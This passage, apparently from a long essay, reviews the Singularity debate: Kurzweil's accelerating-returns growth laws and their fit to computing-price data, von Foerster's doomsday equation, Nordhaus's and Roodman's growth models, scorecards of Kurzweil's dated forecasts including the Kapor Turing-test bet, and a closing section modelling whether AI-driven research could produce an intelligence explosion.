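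Quiggin published the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), joking in the subtitle that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He returned to the subject in November in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). The price of using AI has fallen enormously and demand is growing fast, but he asked whether demand is growing fast enough to bring in the revenue that data centre owners expect. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI will take over the economy. If AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves most others alone, investors will lose most of their money and the boom in data centres will stop. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, but added that nobody can tell for sure.

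AI's success in mathematics doesn't address his argument, because it shows what computing can do, not how much of it people will buy. But a crash wouldn't prove him right about the Singularity either, because a technology can survive its investors' losses, as Britain's railways did after investors lost fortunes on them in the 1840s.

### Religion in technical dress

Many critics call the scenario religious. Its believers expect a transformation, eternal life and minds far greater than any human's, and Kurzweil has called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini list half a dozen critics who accuse him of leaving science for religion, including the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and the essayist Megan O'Gieblyn. O'Gieblyn traces a possible historical link between believers in the Singularity and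 Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who thought evolution was moving towards union with God. The comparison is still popular, and in September 2026 the historian Nils Gilman discussed singularities and raptures with the writer Kevin Kelly in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026).

Even if O'Gieblyn's history is right, a belief's religious origins don't show that it is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers' observations later showed that it was broadly right. The resemblance to religion is also an insult only to people who dislike religion. Cannon, a Mormon who defended the Singularity against Allen, welcomes the resemblance.

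An idea's origins can still be a reason to check it more carefully. People find it easy to believe that they will escape death, and Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, has forecast that science will defeat ageing in time for him to benefit. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes Kurzweil's programme as achieving "the dreams of the ancient religions", but he found Kurzweil a humane idealist and not a fanatic.

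Bringsjord and his co-authors make a different and better charge, that people believe in the Singularity on faith, without an adequate argument for it. This claim about evidence is strong against anyone who calls the Singularity inevitable, but much weaker against people who give it a probability and say what would change their minds.

### Two kinds of disagreement

Fisher and Severini similarly distinguish "strong" believers such as Kurzweil, who treat the transformation as inevitable, from "weak" ones such as Bostrom, who think it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. One plausible obstacle is enough to refute the strong view, but to refute the weak one sceptics have to show that the obstacles will probably prevent the transformation, which Walsh and Thorstad don't quite do.

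Fisher and Severini also argue that much of the debate is not really about AI. They find three underlying disagreements: whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Only the question about biology is mainly about machines. Progress in AI has gone a long way towards answering it, at least for anyone who judges intelligence by what a system can do. The other two are about how history unfolds, and no result in AI can settle them by itself.

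Two people can therefore agree about everything AI did in 2026 and still draw opposite conclusions, because they extrapolate from different precedents. One thinks AI is on the steep middle of an S-curve that will flatten, as the curves for aircraft speed and nuclear power did, while the other thinks this is one more curve in Kurzweil's long series and that another is about to begin.

Fisher and Severini point out that people who think the transformation is inevitable feel pressure to reach it first. Companies and governments that believe they are in a race spend more on AI, so the belief makes rapid progress more likely even if the theory of history behind it is wrong.

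## Does technology speed up as Kurzweil's law says?

Kurzweil's law holds that technology grows exponentially and that the growth rate keeps rising. The evidence for exponential growth is good, but the evidence for a rising rate is mixed. Growth in world output has sped up greatly over the past twelve thousand years, but computing, which he relies on most, has fallen in price more slowly since 2001 than he expected. People tend to call any curve that bends upwards "exponential", but such curves can lead to very different futures.

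### Three growth laws

Take any quantity *x*, such as the computing power that a dollar buys. If it grows in proportion to its own level, its growth rate *r* is constant:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*, which gives *x* = *x*₀ exp(*rt*)

This is exponential growth. The quantity doubles every 0.69/*r* years, however large it gets.

Kurzweil derived such a curve in his 2001 essay from two assumptions. The first is that computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The second is that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, because people use computers to design computers. *W* therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its growth exponential.

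To make the growth rate rise, he added spending on computing, *N*, and assumed that it grows exponentially too. People now add to knowledge at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*:

d*W*/d*t* = *cNW* with *N* = exp(*gt*), which gives *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)]

This is Kurzweil's double exponential. (The solution printed in his essay contains a slip, since its exponent rises only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.)

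Hyperbolic growth is faster still. Here *x* grows in proportion to its own square, so each doubling of *x* also doubles its growth rate:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*², which gives *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *rx*₀*t*)

When *t* reaches 1/(*rx*₀), the denominator is zero and *x* is infinite. All three curves in the table start at a level of 1 and a growth rate of 0.07 a year. In the double exponential, the growth rate itself grows at 0.07 a year.

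| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.76 | 3.33 |
| 14 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 |
| 14.3 | 2.72 | 5.58 | Infinite |
| 50 | 33 | 89 trillion | No value |

The exponential doubles about every ten years forever. The hyperbola first doubles in 7.1 years, then in 3.6, then in 1.8, and so on, reaching infinity after 14.3 years. The double exponential becomes extremely large but stays finite at every date. After five years it differs from the hyperbola by about 1%, far too little to detect in historical data.

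Kurzweil has always said that growth stays finite, and it does in his equations. But he also says that people spend more on a technology because it has become more cost-effective. If spending (*N*) rose in proportion to computing power per dollar (*V*), knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to its own square, following a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. He avoids this by making spending depend only on the date. That is reasonable over long periods, since no industry can spend more than the world produces, but the speed-up in his model then comes from an assumption about budgets.

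The general form is d*x*/d*t* = *rxᵖ*. If the power *p* is above one, *x* becomes infinite at a finite date. If *p* is below one, *x* eventually falls behind every exponential. If ideas get harder to find, so that *p* is one half, *x* reaches about 20 after a century in the example above, while the exponential reaches about 1,100. Steady exponential growth therefore requires *p* to be exactly one, or something outside the equation to keep the growth rate constant.

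### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil's claim is easy to test because he fitted a curve to twentieth-century computers. The curve gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2045.

Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months, which fits his 11,200-fold gain since 2005 but is well above this curve. Over 23 years, doubling at that pace multiplies computing per dollar by about 156,000. Doubling every year, the pace he reported in 2001, would have multiplied it by 8.4 million, or 54 times as much, even without any further speed-up.

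The newer book contains some evidence of acceleration. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959, which works out to one doubling every nineteen months. His figures imply that the doubling time averaged about twenty months until 2005 and about sixteen months since. This is far less than the drop from three years to one that he described in 2001, and even this change depends on a few machines at either end of the series.

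The research group Epoch AI measures something closer to what AI companies pay. Its *Chip performance per dollar* divides the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. Since 2023 this ratio has risen by 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% range 1.4 to 2.3 years). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year.

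Three years of such uneven growth are weak evidence of a long-run trend, but a comparison over a longer period gives almost the same pace. Nvidia's GB300, which was shipping in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, which means cost-effectiveness doubled every 1.7 years on average.

These figures are not quite comparable with Kurzweil's. He plots the best machine available, while Epoch AI averages over the chips people bought, and most buyers paid Nvidia's high margins. Google's TPU v6e chip offered more than twice the average performance per dollar in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays to have it made. The average also leaves out the cost of servers and electricity, and it uses each chip's theoretical peak performance. But a constant markup, or a constant gap between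 theoretical and actual performance, would change the curve's level without changing its slope.

Epoch AI's data also allow a rough test of Kurzweil's explanation for why growth should speed up. Quarterly spending on the chips it tracks rose about sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only about two and a half times. Spending therefore grew even faster than Kurzweil's model requires, but performance per dollar still took much longer to double than his curve predicts. He could reply that new chips take years to design, so the spending will affect performance later, and that most of the money went to manufacturing and profit instead of research. Both replies are fair, though the second also weakens his assumption that more spending on computers brings proportionately more knowledge of how to build them.

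The money has bought more computing in total. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies achieved much of that growth by buying more chips and running them longer, which they can't do indefinitely unless AI brings in enough revenue to pay for it.

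Kurzweil's best defence is that chips are too narrow a measure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software often brings large gains on unchanged hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten a year. At that pace the price halves every four or five months, much faster than on any of Kurzweil's hardware curves. However, some of the fall comes from competition between sellers, and the record covers only a few years. It shows that AI is becoming cheaper very quickly, but not that the pace has been rising for a century, because nothing comparable was on sale in 1950.

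### Who picks the milestones?

Kurzweil's charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, cover billions of years, but their data are much less reliable. Many of the lists he used came from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, who had collected them for a 2002 paper on the growth of complexity. Modis later became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and elsewhere.

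Modis objected that the charts depend on who chose the events. No unit exists for the importance of the Cambrian explosion or the printing press, so each compiler relied on judgement. Most compilers were modern scholars with a similar education, and their lists agree partly because they had read the same books. This makes the fifteen lists much weaker evidence than fifteen independent measurements would be.

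The lists also contain a disproportionate number of recent events. Suppose a historian picks one great event from about 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which fall on a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic scales, whatever happened in between. A historian who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found the same acceleration, with its climax in 1500. Comparing lists drawn up in different centuries would help to distinguish real acceleration from better memory of recent events, because the climax of a real acceleration would not shift to the date of each list.

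Modis's remaining objection is that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If the exponential in the earlier example had a ceiling of 1,000, its growth would slow as it approached that level. After fifty years the limited curve would be at 32 and the unlimited one at 33. After a hundred years they would be at 523 and 1,097. Somebody with only the first fifty years of data couldn't find the ceiling. Kurzweil expects a new S-curve to take over whenever one levels off, but past replacements don't guarantee another, and the whole series could itself be a larger S-curve.

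Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that change had about reached its maximum rate and would now slow down. Given the progress in AI over the past few years, this forecast looks poor. It also relies on the same subjective lists as Kurzweil's chart, so anyone who rejects the chart because of those lists should reject Modis's forecast too.

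Still, memory can't explain all of the acceleration. A world of eight billion people has far more potential inventors than a world of four million, and they can learn of one another's inventions within hours. Estimates of population and output are better evidence of a speed-up than lists of great events, because people and goods can be counted.

### The doomsday that fell last month

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They noted that crowding slows the growth of most populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. But people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger human population might improve its living conditions and grow faster. If the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to population, the number of people added each year rises with the square of the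 population.

Their best fit was very close to that:

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *t* is the year. The denominator reaches zero on 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. That date is a Friday and von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. The fit was serious, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that Napoleon could have used it to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They thought technology would keep pace with population, so their descendants wouldn't starve but would "be squeezed to death."

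The formula did well for several decades. Umpleby's list of papers about it includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's figures with the actual mid-year population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

By 2020 the formula gave more than three and a half times the real population and required growth of over 15% a year. At that rate, even if nobody died, every woman of childbearing age would have needed to have a baby about every twenty months. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula, population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

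The formula depended on a loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food kept more children alive. Ideas continued to spread and food production continued to rise, but richer families began to have fewer children and spend more on each, which broke the loop. Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

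Von Foerster and his colleagues had partly expected something like this. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep the average family at just above two children, and their suggestions included heavy taxes on larger families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that they never believed in the doomsday date and wanted to show that a society can regulate itself. Families later came close to the proposed size, mostly through their own decisions.

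On a graph of 1/*N*, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero. Yakovenko plotted population this way and found an almost straight line from about 1800 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030 if extended. After 2000 the data bend away from it. Before 1700 population grew much more slowly, along a different curve, so no single hyperbola fits the whole of history. He attributes the change around 1700 to industry and fossil fuels.

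Yakovenko then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.2 billion people in 2030. The United Nations, which models births and deaths country by country, expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The UN's method is safer because, as von Foerster's formula showed, a close fit to past data reveals little about the next forty years unless someone checks that the causes still operate. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's extrapolations, although his curve, unlike von Foerster's, never reaches infinity.

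### Nordhaus looks for a speed-up in the economy

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2018, asked how an approaching singularity would show up in economic statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) describes two ways cheap computing could speed up the whole economy. One works through demand, as in Quiggin's case of an elasticity above one.

Growth can also accelerate through production. If a firm needs a worker for every computer, cheaper computers soon stop helping it because it runs out of workers. If computers can replace the workers, the firm can keep expanding by adding machines. Their owners can invest the profits in more machines, and growth accelerates. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which has to be above one for this kind of take-off.

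Nordhaus derived seven tests from these arguments. Three of them check whether productivity growth is rising, whether capital (machines, buildings and software) receives a growing share of income, and whether information technology makes up a growing share of that capital. The economy failed five tests, including the one on productivity growth. It passed the other two because both shares are growing, but they are growing so slowly that Nordhaus put a singularity at least a century away.

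This is good evidence that computers had not accelerated growth by the late 2010s, but weaker evidence about the future. Nordhaus's data predate the current wave of AI, and extending a slow trend for a century assumes that substitution stays about as difficult as it has been. An AI that could do most office work would make substitution much easier within a few years. The tests would still be useful then, because capital's share of income should jump and productivity growth should follow. If AI keeps improving and neither happens, Nordhaus's view will look much stronger.

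### Twelve thousand years of world output

Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for acceleration over a much longer period. He assembled estimates of gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion. Its most recent doubling took from 2000 to 2019, whereas early doublings must have taken millennia. A curve from the hyperbolic family fits this history very well, while a single exponential fits it badly.

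He explained the acceleration with a simple economy that has four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. The inputs and output all start at 1. If people reinvest enough to double the first three inputs each generation while technology stays the same, output also doubles each generation, so it grows exponentially.

If people invest in technology as well, the other inputs double and better technology doubles what they produce, so output rises to 4. People then have four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input, including technology, from 2 to 6. Tripling both technology and the other inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. In the next generation, each input goes from 6 to 42 and output is multiplied by 49. Technology makes the difference because an idea, unlike a factory, can be used by everybody at once. Robert Solow's standard model of growth avoids the explosion by assuming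 that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it.

Roodman also wanted to allow for luck, such as plagues and wars, so he borrowed mathematics that financial economists use to price options. He fitted a model with random shocks and ran it 10,000 times from 2019. Growth went to infinity in practically every run, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of sixteen years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make this outcome possible rather than nearly certain. Roodman (2026), the technical version of the work, repeats the date and concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth.

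The median is only two years after Kurzweil's date, but the agreement means little, because Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing and chose a billionfold threshold, while Roodman's model doesn't include computers. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread and the economy needs natural resources. When he added exhaustible resources to the model, output exploded and then collapsed. He interprets the model's infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could some day surge or crash.

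There are good reasons to doubt the date even as a rough guide to a surge. The sixteen-year range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. The model's early data are also very uncertain. Roodman quotes the compilers of some widely used population figures, who joked that they had "not often" just made numbers up.

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of output for that period are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a small income. Much of the acceleration in Roodman's series is therefore the population acceleration that von Foerster found, and the cause of that acceleration no longer operates.

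Growth has also lagged behind the model. Roodman tested each date by fitting the model only to earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, because industry had sharply sped up growth. At all four dates tested since 1990, output was low compared with the simulations. The simple curve he drew through the data, which leaves out random shocks, reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. The world economy would have to be growing by about 8.5% a year now to stay on that curve, but it has been growing by about 3%.

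Roodman thinks AI is the most likely way for growth to return to the curve. Von Foerster's loop broke because richer people chose to have fewer children, and Solow's model stays stable because its supply of workers doesn't respond to output. A company with machines that can do research could use its revenue to add researchers without waiting for the population to grow. Growth could then accelerate again for the same reason as before, if the extra researchers find new ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

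## How accurate have the dated forecasts been?

Kurzweil graded his own forecasts and counted 86% as correct, a figure his admirers often repeat. Other people have judged similar sets of his forecasts and rated between 7% and 42% of them correct. Much of the difference comes from how they counted. His forecasts about software have been much more accurate than those about bodies and brains, and this matters more than the overall score when assessing his prediction that humans will merge with AI.

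### Five scores

*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) examines 147 forecasts for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a forecast "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within a year or two. He thought this fair because the book gave dates by decade, and because his critics usually said that such things were decades or centuries away. The first two groups make up 86% of the forecasts. He repeated that figure in an interview with Fortune (2017), where he also named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss.

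For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". Of their 531 ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong gave the forecasts two extra years, until 2011, to come true, but told the raters to judge ambiguous statements by what a reader in 1999 would have expected, rather than give them the benefit of the doubt.

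In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 ratings, half of which were an outright "false".

The lowest score comes from a 2022 review of forecasts for 2019 and earlier, taken from Wikipedia's list. The reviewer counted a forecast as correct only if every part of it had come true, and four of 59 met that standard.

| Judge | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
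|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |
| Strict reviewer | Up to 2019 | 59 | 7% | Left out | 93% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of ratings, so they can't show how many forecasts came true. If the ratings for each statement about 2019 are averaged, only three of the 105 averages round to "true", while 32 round to "false".

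### How one forecast gets two verdicts

The judges disagreed on how many forecasts there were. Kurzweil predicted in his book that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A judge who counts this as two forecasts marks the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%, while a judge who counts it as one forecast marks it false.

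Kurzweil also forecast that computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books. He marked this essentially correct, partly because iPods worn on clothing were not much larger than a credit card. The strict reviewer failed it because only the book-sized computers existed. The strict verdict seems fairer, since a reader in 1999 would have expected computers in rings.

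Kurzweil and the reviewer also disagreed about glasses that project images onto the eyes. Kurzweil says he was right because companies sold such displays and some American army units used them, and he had never said they would be common. The reviewer replied that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. On Kurzweil's reading, the forecast could hardly fail, so readers could learn almost nothing about the future from it. He made bolder claims in his talks. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* quotes him telling an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010 and that images would be "written directly to our retina".

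Sometimes a forecast can reasonably be judged either badly wrong or only a few years early. Kurzweil forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. One critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. By his own figures, the fastest computer in 2010 had about an eighth of the speed he had forecast. If speed doubles every year, that shortfall amounts to a three-year delay.

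Armstrong's volunteers asked the most useful question for anyone relying on a date, but none of the scores has a good benchmark. A forecaster can raise his score by adding safe forecasts. For example, the forecast for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong thought even a score of 30% was much better than chance, because many of the forecasts were quite specific. He called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

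### Better on software than on bodies

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but forecast software much more accurately. Several of his software forecasts for 2019, such as translation apps usable in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the few years before.

| Forecast | Published | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
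| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1990 | By 1998 | 1997 |
| Phones commonly translate speech | 1999 | 2009 | First popular apps in late 2009, good ones years later |
| Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 1999 | 2019 | Neural networks are |
| Most chips use carbon nanotubes | 1999 | 2019 | They still use silicon |
| Virtual touch is fully convincing | 1999 | 2019 | Every volunteer who rated it chose "false" |
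| Powered exoskeletons let paraplegic people walk | 1990 | Early 2000s | Limited use two decades later |
| Life expectancy exceeds 100 | 1999 | 2019 | About 79 in the United States |
| Medicine adds over a year of life expectancy every year | 2001 | 2011 | Not yet |

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast started from a wrong figure. He wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy annually, but Americans were gaining about a fifth of a year. He has since moved the date at which medicine outpaces ageing from 2011 to 2029, in a 2016 forecast, and then to 2032, in 2026. The date has moved back 21 years since 2001, but only three of those years were added in the past ten.

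Kurzweil expected progress in biology to speed up because reading the genome had turned it into an information technology. By his account, the cost of reading DNA had halved every year since 1990. But cheaper DNA data doesn't shorten clinical trials. His successful forecasts about implants are also less impressive than they look. He correctly forecast wide use of cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, but they were already spreading slowly in 1999 and continued to do so.

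### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by then. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002).

The rules, in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each exchange typed messages with one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

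- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor gives the computer until the end of 2029 and allows it to invent a life story. Each man appoints one member of the committee that chooses the judges, and those two members pick a third. The rules bar anyone with machine-enhanced intelligence from judging or competing, and the computer can't contain biological neurons. The bet is therefore about a machine alone, which is the stage before humans merge with machines in Kurzweil's scenario.

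AI has already passed easier versions of the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants, in which each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 what sort of character to play, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. In a Finnish experiment reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

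The San Diego conversations lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a repeat of the study, so judges in the bet will have at least eight times as long to catch a mistake. Kurzweil hasn't tried to win by accepting an easier test. When people announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he posted a transcript that showed the chatbot's weaknesses, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

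Forecasters thought Kurzweil would probably win the bet, which was still open in October 2025. That month, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an AI an 85% chance of passing in time, in answer to Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In July, traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had put his chance at 60%. That market resolves in his favour only if the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, announces that he has won, so someone also has to organise the trials.

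A win for either man would be weaker evidence about machine intelligence than it seemed in 2002. Ben Bergen, one of the San Diego researchers, said the programs succeeded by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing how much they knew. Judges would recognize a machine that solved a research problem in seconds. AI could therefore surpass people at most mental work and still fail the bet's test because it was bad at imitating an ordinary person.

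In 2010, Kurzweil described a film he was producing in which an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thought his own view of the future would have proved essentially correct. That is reasonable, because four years is a small error in a forecast made three decades ahead.

### What forecasters expect now

Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window that ends a year after the bet does. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and the rest of the forecast is still open. A 25-year window is easier to hit than a single date, but Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 allowed 35 years and was still wrong. Vinge was less accurate about how superhuman intelligence would be reached. He thought intelligence amplification would be easier than AI, but AI has so far advanced much faster.

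Dates this early used to be unusual. In 2010 Chalmers said only that human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100. Allen and Greaves argued in 2011 that even 2045 was too soon, and Walsh's 2016 estimate was between 2046 and 2056. By October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus for an AI passing a long, adversarial Turing test was May 2029, and users gave a 96% chance of human-machine parity before 2040.

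Other forecasters still expect a long wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. Outperforming these professionals is a much harder test than holding a conversation, so the answers don't directly contradict those on Metaculus.

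Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Epoch AI compared a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer tasks and 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but AI scored 72.6% and 82%. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

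This is weak evidence that 2047 is more likely too late than too early, because people can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks plausible for a machine that matches people at most mental work, though few experts would have said so when he first published it.

### If the machines are on time and the nanobots are late

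Kurzweil's date for mature nanotechnology slipped by about a decade between his books of 2005 and 2024, or about half a year per year. If the nanobots were due around 2035 when he wrote the later book, 11 years ahead, continued slippage at that pace would double the wait and delay them until around 2046. Human-level AI in 2029 would then come about 17 years before the nanobots. If superintelligence followed human-level AI quickly, it would not include humans for most of that time, unless it were a network that people could join without an implant.

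Two books are weak evidence of a trend, and the estimated wait depends heavily on how fast the forecast date slips. If Kurzweil's date for nanobots slipped as fast as his date for outrunning ageing has since 2001, the wait would grow from 11 years to almost 70. AI could shorten the delay by designing better devices, although they would still need trials in patients.

The lead also depends on when AI arrives. If AI arrives in 2047, as the median superforecaster expects for the harder milestone, and nanobots are ready in 2046, people could merge with machines before the machines overtook them. The merger Kurzweil predicts may therefore be more likely if AI arrives nearly twenty years later than his best-known forecast than if it arrives on schedule.

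## Is AI already improving itself?

AI now does much of the work of building better AI, though people still direct it. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, models are improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, and AI is probably the main cause. It is much less clear whether the pace will keep rising by itself, as an intelligence explosion requires. If it does, people may have very little time to join their brains to AI before it overtakes them.

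### When improvement runs away

If AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency would double the number of AI researchers those chips could run. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the balance between this growth and the rising difficulty of research with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. In its simplest form, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

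For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last and takes 0.79 times as long. If the first takes twelve months, all the later ones together take about 46 more, so efficiency reaches infinity after about 58 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

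| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below one. Nobody knows how many doublings would come first. An explosion that ended after four doublings would make software sixteen times as efficient, a large gain that might still fall well short of superintelligence.

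The formula also assumes that people do none of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models what happens while some tasks still need a person. In that case, running more AI researchers on the same chips is not enough for runaway improvement. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will limit the speed of progress.

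### Estimates of *r*

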